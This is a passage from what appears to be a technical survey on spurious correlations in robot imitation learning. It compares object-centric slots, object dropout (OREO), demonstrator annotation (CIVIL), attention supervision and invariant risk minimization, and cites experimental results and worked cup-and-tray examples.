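| **Slot A after the round** | | 1.61 | 2.50 |
| **Slot B after the round** | | −1.61 | −2.50 |

After two rounds, slot A is the average of the cup patches and slot B the average of the cloth patches. A different random start could have swapped them, so a policy has to recognise a slot by its content rather than its place in the list.

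The maps k, q and v are learned by training the module together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from the slots. DINOSAUR, a version for real photographs, reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels.

Each patch's shares add up to 1, so the cloth always ends up in some slot. Slot attention groups patches by how they look, not by what the demonstrator did, so a slot can contain half an object or two objects. *LIFD* (2026) states that its robot policy, which is built on slot attention, does not assume that each slot matches one physical object.

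### Slots compared with global and dense features

Most of the direct comparisons come from one group at the École Centrale de Lyon. Its first test, in simulation, had mixed results. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) trained policies on 2,000 demonstrations per task. Each policy used a frozen vision network, either SAVi, which outputs slots, or R3M or DINO, which output global features.

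When pushing a red cube to a target, R3M succeeded 88% of the time and SAVi 69%. With distractors in unseen colours, R3M fell to 26% and SAVi only to 55%. R3M stayed ahead with unseen background colours (70% against 60%) and with distractors of new sizes (76% against 56%). DINO never succeeded. Only SAVi could pick up the cube and hold it at a set position, succeeding 56% of the time in familiar scenes and 44% to 51% in changed ones. No policy could put the cube in a bin. Unlike the other two networks, SAVi had also trained on images from these tasks, so the slots may not be the only reason for its successes.

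The 2026 comparison isolates the effect of the slots better because it includes the same pretrained network, DINOv2, with and without a slot attention layer on top. All the vision networks were frozen, and all the policies had the same architecture. The simulated tests used MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks. For the real tests, Chapin and colleagues used a Franka arm. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as putting cans in a bin, and ran 48 trials per condition.

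| Features | MetaWorld, distractors | MetaWorld, textures | MetaWorld, lighting | Franka, distractors | Franka, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M (global) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VC-1 (global) | 6% | 0% | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 (dense) | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Theia (dense) | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOv2 (dense) | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOv2 with slots, trained on photographs | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
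| DINOv2 with slots, trained on robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

Adding slots trained on ordinary photographs clearly helped with new textures and lighting. When there were distractors, it nearly halved the success rate in MetaWorld but raised it on the Franka from about 3 trials in 48 to 13.

The researchers also tried a pipeline that segments objects with a separate pretrained model, and it failed to learn the tasks. But they had removed the objects' coordinates from its output, which would handicap any robot that has to reach for something. The failure is therefore weak evidence against segmentation in general.

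*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports nearly the same MetaWorld results, so the two papers do not count as independent evidence on MetaWorld. DINOv2's average over the three kinds of shift did change, from 18% in the 2025 paper to 39% in the 2026 one, which shrinks the lead of the photograph-trained slots from 28 points to 7.

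The 2025 paper adds tests on a cheap SO-100 arm, with ten trials for each of five tasks. The best slot-based policy succeeded 72% of the time in the original scene, 58% with new lighting and 50% with new textures, but only 24% with distractors. Theia, a network distilled from several others, including CLIP, reached 32% both with and without distractors. CLIP learned to match images with text, and the researchers suspect that this link to language helps the policy ignore irrelevant patches.

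### Too few slots, or too many

The slot layer had ten slots, and distractors can use them up. When Chapin and colleagues looked at how the layer divided cluttered images, they found "slot merging", in which a distractor's features ended up in the slot for the target or the gripper. The slots for the background and the arm hardly changed.

Using more slots reduced the problem but lowered success in the original scenes. The researchers kept the vision network fixed and trained a new policy for each number of slots. Success among MetaWorld distractors rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with twenty. In the original scenes, success fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% at the higher numbers. The researchers suggest that in an uncluttered scene the extra slots break one object into parts, which leaves the policy with more items to sort through.

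None of these experiments is a crossed test, so they measure robustness to unfamiliar scenes and not whether slots remove a shortcut.

### Pretraining on robot video

A slot layer trained only on photographs may divide a robot's workspace badly, so the group also trained it on video from three large robot datasets, BridgeData V2, Fractal and DROID. The 2025 version used over 188,000 recordings. The layer learned only to reconstruct visual features, without access to the robots' actions.

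In the MetaWorld tests, this raised success with distractors from 21% to 46% but lowered it from 48% to 36% with new textures and from 71% to 65% with new lighting. On the Franka, it improved both conditions. On the SO-100 arm, robot video raised the success of VIDEOSAUR, a slot network that also models motion between frames, by 6 points with new textures and 8 points with new lighting, and left it about the same with distractors (26% and 24%). The average over all shifts rose in every case, by 3 to 13 points, but which shift benefits seems to depend on the setup.

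On the Franka tasks in their original setting, pretraining on BridgeData V2, Fractal and DROID together gave 56% success, compared with 45% for BridgeData V2 alone, 38% for Fractal and 26% for DROID. Pretraining on photographs gave 48%. With 48 trials each, only the larger gaps are reliable, but robot video from a single source does not appear to beat a varied set of photographs.

### The cup next to the bowl

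Suppose slot attention worked perfectly. In every demonstration, the robot picks up a cup at position c, and a bowl stands 10 cm to the left, at b = c − 10. The policy receives both positions as separate, exact numbers and has to output where to reach. Any rule of the form

x = w c + (1 − w)(b + 10)

gives x = c in every demonstration, whatever the value of w. With w = 1, the robot goes to the cup. With w = 0, it goes to the spot 10 cm to the right of the bowl. If somebody later puts the cup at 40 cm and the bowl at 60 cm, the first rule reaches for 40 and the second for 70, where there is nothing. A policy with w = 0.5 reaches for 55.

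*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the source of the cup and bowl example, proves this for linear policies in general. Let each row of Z contain the inputs from one moment of the demonstrations, and let W* be the correct weights. If the inputs depend on one another, there are nonzero weights V for which ZV = 0, so W* + V fits the demonstrations exactly as well as W*. Once the objects move independently, ZV is no longer zero, and the two sets of weights produce different actions. The proof requires an exact relationship between the inputs, because with a weaker one a single set of weights fits best. The paper nonetheless states that any correlation is enough.

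Separating the cup from the bowl therefore does not show which one the demonstrator was reaching for. It may even make the policy more likely to use the bowl as a cue, because the bowl's position is now easier to pick out.

Robots can also fail to select the right object even when they receive an explicit label for it. In *DOCIR* (Emukpere, Deffayet and colleagues, 2025), simulated arms learned by reinforcement learning to pick one of several objects, with a different target in each episode. One policy received a separate masked image of each object and a code for the target. It succeeded 56% of the time with three objects on the table and 3% with nine. Another policy received the same pixels grouped into three images, showing the robot, the target and everything else. It succeeded 95% of the time with three objects and 94% with nine. Merging the target with the other objects made learning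 fail again, while merging the robot with either group did little harm. The policies were simple networks without attention, which may be why the first could not match the code to an image. The grouping helped because it sorted the objects by their role in the task before the policy saw them.

*SlotVLA* (2025) scores each slot by its relevance to the instruction and passes only the highest-scoring slots to the policy. Given "Pick up the cup", the filter should drop the bowl's slot. This depends on the instruction mentioning everything that matters, and on the filter not having learned the word "cup" from scenes that always contained a bowl.

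One way to check whether a policy relies on the object named in its instruction is to remove that object from the scene. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) includes real-robot tests with instructions for which the correct response is to pick up nothing. A robot that finds the cup by looking for the bowl would still reach when the cup is missing.

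### OREO: hiding one kind of object at a time

If a team can't tell which object matters, it can at least keep the policy from depending on a single one. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this called OREO.

Their method first trains an autoencoder on the demonstration images. It divides each image into a grid and replaces the features of each cell with the nearest entry from a learned codebook of 512 codes. Cells with similar content, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code or a similar one. When the policy trains, a random draw removes each code with probability 0.5, and every cell with a removed code goes blank. The loss is

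−log π(a_t | f(o_t) ⊙ M_t),

where f(o_t) is the policy's own feature grid and M_t is 0 in the blank cells and 1 elsewhere. Ordinary dropout blanks individual features at random, so other features usually still reveal the same object. OREO removes all of the object at once, at least if it has a code to itself.

The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games, with the previous action printed on the screen as in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues. They normalized the scores so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

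| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout of single features | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| DropBlock (removes random squares) | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| De Haan's method without interaction | 71.7% | 36.2% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO had the best score in 15 games, but it did worse than plain behavioural cloning in a few, including Asterix and Breakout. DropBlock, which hides regions without using information about objects, achieved more than half of OREO's gain in mean score and most of its gain in median score. Much of the benefit therefore came from hiding whole regions, and a smaller part came from choosing them by content.

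OREO also raised success rates in CARLA, a driving simulator, where policies learned from 150 demonstrations. Success rose from 75% to 87% on straight routes, from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 17% to 36% on full navigation. With other traffic, navigation success rose from 18% to 30%.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO does not identify what causes the expert's actions. Instead, it encourages the policy to use all objects about equally. In a linear version of the cup and bowl example, if training hides each object independently half of the time and positions are measured from their averages, the best weights are one third for each object. When the bowl moves 12 cm and the cup stays, the robot's aim still shifts by 4 cm, which is better than following the bowl completely but enough to miss the cup.

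The cloth and the trays are a more favourable case because OREO hides parts of the image but never the instruction. When the cloth is hidden, the policy has to use the instruction to choose a tray. However, it could still learn to follow the cloth whenever it is visible and use the instruction only when the cloth is hidden.

### Asking the demonstrator

The person giving a demonstration usually knows which objects matter. In CIVIL, that person sticks small printed markers on the important objects and says aloud what to pay attention to, for instance "pick up the cup". The cameras record the markers' positions. A segmentation model finds the objects the person mentioned or marked, and the software blacks out everything outside the boxes around them. It also paints over the markers so that the policy cannot learn to rely on them.

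Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder f converts the blacked-out image y′ into features, some of which have to match the marker positions, and the policy learns to act on these features. The robot will have no boxes or markers when it works alone, so in the second phase another encoder, c, learns to produce the same features from the full image y. Its loss is

Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²,

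where x is the state of the arm.

The shortcut can come back in the second phase. If the bowl is always beside the cup, c could predict the cup's position from the bowl's and still match the features perfectly. Dai and colleagues optionally add what they call play data, which are images of the objects in other arrangements, with markers and spoken labels but no demonstrated actions. They introduced play data to cover new positions, but it also removes the correlation if the bowl moves separately from the cup. Moving a bowl and taking a picture takes less work than recording another demonstration.

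CIVIL's tests on a real arm come closer to a crossed test than most in this field. In the demonstrations for the cooking task, a tomato can always stood nearby when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it had to scoop meat. In another task, a bowl always stood in front of the cup the robot had to pick up. The test scenes broke these links. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL outperformed both alternatives on all four tasks. One alternative, Task-VIOLA, succeeded less than 15% of the time even though it received a cut-out image of the correct object. It also received features of the full image, so it could still use the wrong objects, and its object detector often failed once the gripper touched something.

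A box around an object can still contain irrelevant features. In the training demonstrations for pulling a bowl to the middle of the table, the bowl always contained a plastic eggplant. The eggplant lies inside the bowl's box, so blacking out the rest of the image leaves it visible. All methods did worst on this task, although it also required the longest sequence of movements.

Marking objects takes time that could go into more demonstrations, so a study gave ten people five minutes with each method to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They recorded about 11 demonstrations on average without markers and 9 with them. Policies trained on samples of this data, matched for teaching time, succeeded about 40% of the time with behavioural cloning and over 77% with CIVIL. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before. Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an important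 object or name an irrelevant one.

With eye tracking, nobody has to name the relevant objects. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in CARLA. Their loss penalises differences between where people looked and where the policy's vision network is most active. The policy needs gaze data only during training. GABRIL's improvement over behavioural cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's on Atari and 76% larger in CARLA. Adding GABRIL to OREO also improved OREO. The approach assumes that irrelevant factors do not affect where people look. If someone glanced at the bowl to avoid knocking it over, their gaze would mark it as important.

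### Artificial Foveated Perception

Asking for markers in every new task would be tedious with large VLAs, but a network trained on many annotated recordings can predict what matters. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained such a network on recordings from several robot datasets. Annotators clicked on the relevant regions in a few frames, and software extended the labels to the rest of each video. Given an image and an instruction, the network outputs a mask with values near 1 for the robot and task-relevant objects, and near 0 elsewhere.

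The mask serves only as a training target. While a VLA learns a new task, the method averages how much attention it gives to each image patch. If ā is this attention and w is the mask, both scaled to add up to 1, the loss is

L = L_action + λ ‖ā − w‖².

The two terms often conflict, meaning that a step that improves the attention would make the actions worse. When they do, the method removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient, which happened in 11,152 of 20,000 steps in one run. The robot doesn't need the mask after training, whereas GreenAug's learned background mask had to work in every new room.

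Other work also links attention to the wrong region with failure. *DTP* (2026) reports that in every VLA it tested, success fell as attention to irrelevant regions rose. According to *TAG* (2026), VLAs in cluttered scenes mostly fail by narrowly missing the target or acting on the wrong object, not because the motion is too difficult.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 generated demonstrations each. The changed scenes contained three to five unrelated objects in random materials. For π0.5 on a coffee-making task, the extra loss raised success with these distractors from 58% to 85%, while success in the original scene barely changed (90% and 92%). π0.5's average success over all eight tasks rose from 41% to 71% with distractors and from 83% to 88% without them. The other three models, SmolVLA, OpenVLA and Motus, also improved with distractors on every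 task.

They then trained π0.5 on a real arm with 300 demonstrations per task and ran 30 trials per condition:

| Task | Original scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a drawer | 73% → 83% | 30% → 67% |
| Assemble a lamp | 57% → 67% | 20% → 53% |
| Assemble a table | 40% → 50% | 13% → 37% |
| Fold cloth | 67% → 73% | 47% → 57% |
| Put clothes in a cabinet | 63% → 70% | 23% → 53% |

The changes were spare furniture parts on the table, socks next to the cloth, and a cabinet door that had always been closed in training. The gain with cloth could be chance, but the other gains are too large and consistent for that.

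The paper also reports that the overlap between π0.5's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. This is weak evidence that the policy stopped using shortcuts, because the loss trains attention to match such masks. The policy can also attend to a patch without using the object in it. By the later layers of a VLA, the features at the cup's position can include information from the rest of the image, such as the colour of the cloth. The policy could then attend almost only to the cup and still choose the tray by the cloth.

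The success rates are better evidence, but none comes from a crossed test. The masks should help in such a test, because they depend on the instruction and would exclude a bowl that only happened to be beside the cup. But they cannot separate two properties of the same object. If every cup that belongs in the left tray is red and the instruction names the tray, the mask still includes the cup's colour.

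## Invariant risk minimization across sets of demonstrations

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to identify misleading cues without anyone marking what matters in an image. It needs demonstrations grouped by the conditions under which they were recorded, and these groups are called environments. Suppose two laboratories record the task with the cup and the two trays. The blue cloth goes with the left tray in 90% of the first laboratory's demonstrations and 80% of the second's, while the instruction determines the tray in the same way in both. The cloth is suspect because its reliability varies between the laboratories.

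In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue that a cause predicts its effect in the same way everywhere, while a spurious cue's reliability tends to change with the circumstances. They turn this idea into a training objective. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling data discards the information about which relationships change.

### The objective and its practical version

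IRM splits the policy into two parts. The first part, Φ, converts the input into features, and the second, w, converts the features into an action. R^e(w∘Φ) is the average loss of the combined policy in environment e. The objective is

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R^e(w̄∘Φ) for every e.

Here w̄ stands for any alternative to w. The constraint requires the same w to be the best choice in each environment, given the features. If Φ keeps the cloth's colour and the instruction leaves some doubt about the action, the best w for the first laboratory relies on the colour more than the best w for the second. No single w is then best for both, so Φ has to discard the colour.

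Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for every environment at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ].

Φ now outputs the action itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the loss in environment e would change if all outputs were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient isn't zero, w = 1 is not the best choice for that environment, and the objective adds a penalty. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

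### A worked example with a cup and a cloth

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables, which fit a variant of the cup task. X₁ is the cup's position, Y is the spot where the demonstrator reaches, and X₂ is the position of a cloth. Before each recording, the demonstrator tells a helper the planned spot, and the helper lays the cloth there. All positions are in centimetres from their average:

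X₁ = noise with variance s
Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The cup causes the action, and the planned action causes the cloth's position. The variance s is 10 in one laboratory and 20 in the other. Ordinary least-squares regression on both variables gives

Ŷ = X₁/(s + 1) + s X₂/(s + 1).

| Rule | Weight on the cup | Weight on the cloth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
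| Best fit in the first laboratory (s = 10) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Best fit in the second laboratory (s = 20) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best fit to the pooled data | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cup only, on the pooled data | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The best weights on the two variables differ between the laboratories, so the pooled rule violates the constraint. A regression on the cup alone gives a weight of 1 in both laboratories. If somebody later moves the cloth by 20 cm, the pooled rule misses by almost 19 cm, while the cup-only rule is unaffected.

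The table also shows why ordinary training never finds the second rule, which uses only the cup. Its error is 16 times that of the first rule, because the cloth helps predict where the demonstrator is about to reach. In this example, the only linear rules with no IRMv1 penalty are the cup-only rule and one that always outputs zero, which has an even larger error. But minimising the IRMv1 loss with any finite λ leaves some weight on the cloth, about 0.12 when λ = 10,000.

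### When demonstrations are too consistent for IRM to matter

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 with a neural network on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 17.1% test accuracy, IRMv1 reached 66.9%, and a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0%.

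The wrong labels matter to this result because they make the digit a less reliable predictor than the colour, so ordinary training encourages the model to rely on colour. Without them, a model could fit every image by using the digit, so ordinary training would encourage that too. The paper acknowledges that ordinary training is especially useful when some rule fits all environments perfectly.

Robot demonstrations are often closer to that case. If the demonstrator always obeys the instruction, the cloth rule is wrong in 10% to 20% of the two laboratories' recordings and the instruction rule is never wrong. Ordinary training therefore already favours the instruction, although it may stop before the cloth's influence is gone. IRM is more useful for parts of a motion that the known causes predict only roughly, such as the exact spot where a person grasps a cup.

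IRM can't fix the original Monday and Tuesday recordings either. If a team treats each day as an environment, the same w is optimal in both because the cloth rule makes no errors on either day, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The constraint compares environments only where the same feature values occur in both, and no table appears on both days.

### Invariant Causal Imitation Learning

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, developed a method for imitation from recordings alone, called ICIL. It converts each observation x into two representations. One network, φ, is the same for all environments and produces s = φ(x), which should contain the causes of the demonstrator's action. A separate network for each environment produces η, which should contain everything else. The policy π receives only s, and its loss is behavioural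 cloning:

L_π = −Σ_e E[log π(a | φ(x))].

Four further terms shape the representations and the policy:

- An adversarial term makes it hard for a classifier to tell from s which environment an observation came from.
- A prediction term requires s and η, together with the action, to predict the next observation.
- An independence term reduces the mutual information between s and η.
- An energy term keeps the imitator near the demonstrator's states.

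For the energy term, ICIL first trains a network E that gives low values to observations like the demonstrator's and high values to others. The policy then chooses an action, the learned model predicts the next observation x̄, and ICIL adds E(x̄) to the loss. This discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar situations and doesn't require running the policy in the real environment.

ICIL's adversarial term relies on a stronger assumption than the IRM penalty does, namely that s has the same distribution in every environment. If one laboratory mostly records the left tray, the instruction can be used to predict the laboratory, and the adversarial term pushes the instruction out of s. IRM allows the distribution of a cause to change between environments, as the spread of cup positions does in the worked example.

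Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on four simulated control tasks with 1 to 20 demonstrations per training environment. In three of them, they added misleading variables by copying real ones and multiplying the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random number between −1 and 1 in the test. In the fourth, the Atari game BeamRider, they rotated the screen 10 degrees left or right in training but not in the test. ICIL consistently earned higher scores than the other methods. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to those methods generally didn't help and made training less stable.

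They also used hospital records to predict when clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. They added a yes-or-no variable that agreed with the clinician's decision in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other, so its opposite was a strong predictor of the decision. In the test, the variable agreed with the decision in 80% of cases.

| Method | Test accuracy without IRMv1 | Test accuracy with IRMv1 |
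|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | not applicable |

The invariant risk minimization penalty helped behavioural cloning slightly but hurt RCAL, ValueDICE and EDM, which are other methods for imitation from fixed recordings. ICIL's lead here can't come from avoiding drift into unfamiliar states, because the test only compares predicted actions with recorded ones. It may come from the adversarial term, the other representation losses or both.

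### The penalty in adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. The policy then acts in the environment and earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. A discriminator can use a shortcut too. If it identifies the demonstrator by an irrelevant detail, the policy earns reward for reproducing that detail.

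In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) add the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's loss. They propose drawing environments from demonstrators who behave differently and from the policy's attempts at different stages of its training.

Their first experiment was a navigation task on a flat plane, in which each of ten demonstrators passed through a different intermediate point on the way to the goal. The researchers tried four penalty strengths with two imitation methods and four training schedules, and compared each of the 32 combinations with the unpenalized version. The penalized version scored higher in 16 of them, which doesn't support the consistent positive effect they describe.

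The results on four simulated walking and running robots were much better. The penalty raised the average score in all 16 combinations of robot, imitation method and learning algorithm. In one combination, which used a four-legged robot, the average rose from 2,163 to 4,291. Several scores varied widely between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in all 16 combinations.

It's less clear that the penalty removed a shortcut, because the researchers didn't add a misleading cue to the walking tasks or change the conditions for the test. The penalty may have helped by making the discriminator less confident, which many kinds of penalty can do. An overconfident discriminator gives the policy little useful feedback. A different gradient penalty did better than IRMv1 in one of the 16 combinations, though it was usually worse.

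### Invariant prediction in block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of control, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a block MDP, each observation can come from only one hidden state. The paper considers several environments that share hidden states, physics and rewards but look different. For a robot that washes dishes, the same kitchen with two different wallpapers would be two such environments.

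They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the environments differ, a robot can safely discard every variable that doesn't affect the reward directly or through later states. Variables that affect the reward only through later states matter because a robot has to plan ahead. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities.

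When the variables are already separate and their relations are linear, a statistical test can find the ones to keep, although the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with an adversarial term like ICIL's. They trained models to predict what a simulated running robot would do next, using two background colours, and tested them on two others. Their method had a lower error than training on the pooled data. IRM's error started much higher and fell very slowly, and they found IRM "very brittle to tune".

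In one imitation experiment, the network learned to copy an expert runner from images taken at two camera angles and was tested on a third. Its test error on the expert's actions grew, but more slowly than that of networks trained without the adversarial term.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM can fail even with unlimited data. In their linear model, IRM reliably finds the right rule only if there are more environments than independent spurious features.

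For example, suppose the cloth and a lamp both give a noisy signal about which tray is correct, with equal and independent noise. In the first laboratory, the cloth's signal has strength 3 and the lamp's has strength 1. In the second, the strengths are 1 and 3. Each cue's strength varies, but their sum has strength 4 in both laboratories, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both. IRM keeps the sum because using it lowers the loss. A third laboratory where both signals have strength 1 would reveal that the sum is unreliable. But a camera image may contain far more than two such cues, and ruling out their combinations could take hundreds of laboratories, which few teams have.

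In practice, IRM has sometimes worked with fewer environments. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulated regressions with ten spurious variables and three environments, and IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training. Bae, Choi and Lee also report success where IRMv1 fails for lack of environments (*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2021). They update a network on one environment, measure its loss on the others and adjust the starting weights to lower that loss. This approximates the original IRM objective more closely than IRMv1 does, but the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues also covers that objective, so the closer approximation can't by itself explain the success.

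For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a policy much like the hybrid rule from the cup example. It uses only the right features on almost all inputs from the training environments, so its penalty is tiny. On inputs that look different enough, it uses the spurious cues as an ordinarily trained network would. If those cues reverse at test time, it is wrong nearly every time. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out such a policy, though training may not find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments cover the whole range of possible conditions, ordinary training should also work.

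### What the practical version leaves out

IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all of a predictor's outputs up or down would lower the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) shows that a predictor can pass this check in every environment and still use a spurious cue.

In their example, the answer is −1 or +1, which could stand for the left and right trays. A reliable feature disagrees with the answer 10% of the time in every environment. A spurious feature disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The researchers calculated the best rule for each objective:

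| Objective | Output when both features indicate +1 | Output when only the reliable one does | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling check | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The scaling check made the rule depend more on the spurious feature than ordinary training did. All three rules still choose the same side in every case, so the harm is in how far the output moves. That could matter for a robot that treats the output as a position, since an output of 0.29 would put the cup near the middle, between the two trays.

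Kamath and colleagues also found the original objective very sensitive to limited data. Even when a feature is a true cause, two samples from different environments almost never match exactly, so a strict constraint can reject the right features. Robot datasets often contain only tens of demonstrations per task.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020), who had both helped write the original IRM paper, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks and tried three ways of choosing settings such as λ. Each cell below gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then of IRM.

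| Data used to choose the settings | Average of seven datasets | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0%, 66.0% | 52.0%, 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8%, 62.9% | 34.2%, 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9%, 69.2% | 58.5%, 70.2% |

IRM did not improve the average by as much as one point. On the coloured digits, it had a large advantage only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test environment, which is a serious problem for a method meant to handle unknown conditions. Held-out demonstrations from the training environments contain the same misleading cue, so choosing λ by the loss on those demonstrations favours policies that use the cue.

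However, the average isn't a good measure of IRM's intended use. In the other six datasets, the environments differ in how the images look, for example as photographs or cartoons, but probably not in how a cue relates to the correct answer, so IRM has little to correct. A robotics team could also choose λ by running a crossed test, which needs no new demonstrations. Testing 20 candidate policies with 20 trials each would take 400 trials on the robot.

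### What can serve as an environment

The reliability of the spurious cue must differ between environments, while the effect of the true causes stays the same. A random split of the demonstrations doesn't work, because both halves have the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious links or break the real one. For example, grouping the demonstrations by the tray the robot used would make the action constant within each group.

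Laboratories or recording sites differ in furniture, lighting and cameras, so the reliability of many cues varies between them. For IRM to work across sites, they also need to record the same tasks. Most sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment have no task in common, so IRM would have little to compare there.

Demonstrations are easy to group by demonstrator, but people move differently. If a left-handed person approaches the cup from the other side, the same cup position leads to a different action, and IRM could discard the cup's position as unreliable. Adding the demonstrator's identity to the inputs would avoid this, but it would be unclear which identity the robot should use after training.

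**Cameras** are of limited use if they film the same demonstrations, because the cloth appears with the left tray equally often in both views, and comparing the views can't reveal that correlation. Such images can still teach a network that two views show the same scene. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) does this with a contrastive loss instead of IRM, using images of motionless scenes under different viewpoints, lighting and clutter.

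Augmentation lets a team set a cue's reliability directly. If an editor replaces the table with one of the two originals, chosen at random, in 10% of one group of demonstrations and 50% of another, the cloth and the tray agree in 95% and 75% of demonstrations. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses this approach to build environments of varying cue strength for text classification. In the cup example, though, the editor could randomize the table in every demonstration, which removes the correlation without IRM. IRM is most promising for finding cues that nobody has noticed, but an editor can vary only the cues the team has already identified.

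*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) points out that many datasets have no environment labels. Some methods try to infer the environments, but the two-worlds example from Lin and colleagues shows that pooled data alone can't always reveal the right ones. A cue that is equally reliable in every environment also passes IRM's test, just as a cause would. An example is a cloth that goes with the left tray 90% of the time in every environment.

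Robots also perform many tasks, and which features are irrelevant changes between tasks and even within one task. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) raises this as a general difficulty for representations that remove irrelevant variation. It instead edits images in ways that preserve the task and checks which edits change a trained policy's actions. Because Φ also receives the instruction, IRM can in principle use a cloth's colour when sorting laundry and ignore it when putting away a cup. To learn this, it would need environments where the colour predicts the action with varying reliability in the cup task but constant reliability in the laundry task.

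### Tests on physical robots

A search found no papers from 2025 or 2026 that apply the IRM penalty to physical robots or VLAs. All the imitation experiments described above used simulations, games or hospital records, and most gave the learner a few numbers instead of camera images.

Recent robotics work on invariance mostly uses losses other than invariant risk minimization. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) comes closest to testing shortcut removal in a VLA. Its contrastive method, DILL, reduced a shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05 in a simulated test that crossed task with camera view. DILL creates the variation it needs by transforming recorded videos, so it doesn't need several laboratories to record the same task.

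## Adversarial and contrastive losses that weaken visual cues

Invariant risk minimization needs groups of demonstrations in which the cue's reliability varies. An adversarial loss can work on a single set of recordings, even if the cue is always reliable, as the cloth is in the original cup recordings. During training, a second network learns to identify the table from the policy's visual features, and the loss pushes the policy towards features that make this network fail. A contrastive loss compares pairs of images and pushes the policy towards similar features for the same situation seen under different conditions.

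### Gradient reversal

An adversarially trained policy has an encoder that converts the image into features, an action network that computes the action from those features and the instruction, and a classifier that predicts from the features alone which table the image shows. A weak classifier would fail even on features that reveal the table, so training should update the classifier's weights to lower its loss, while updating the encoder's weights to raise that loss.

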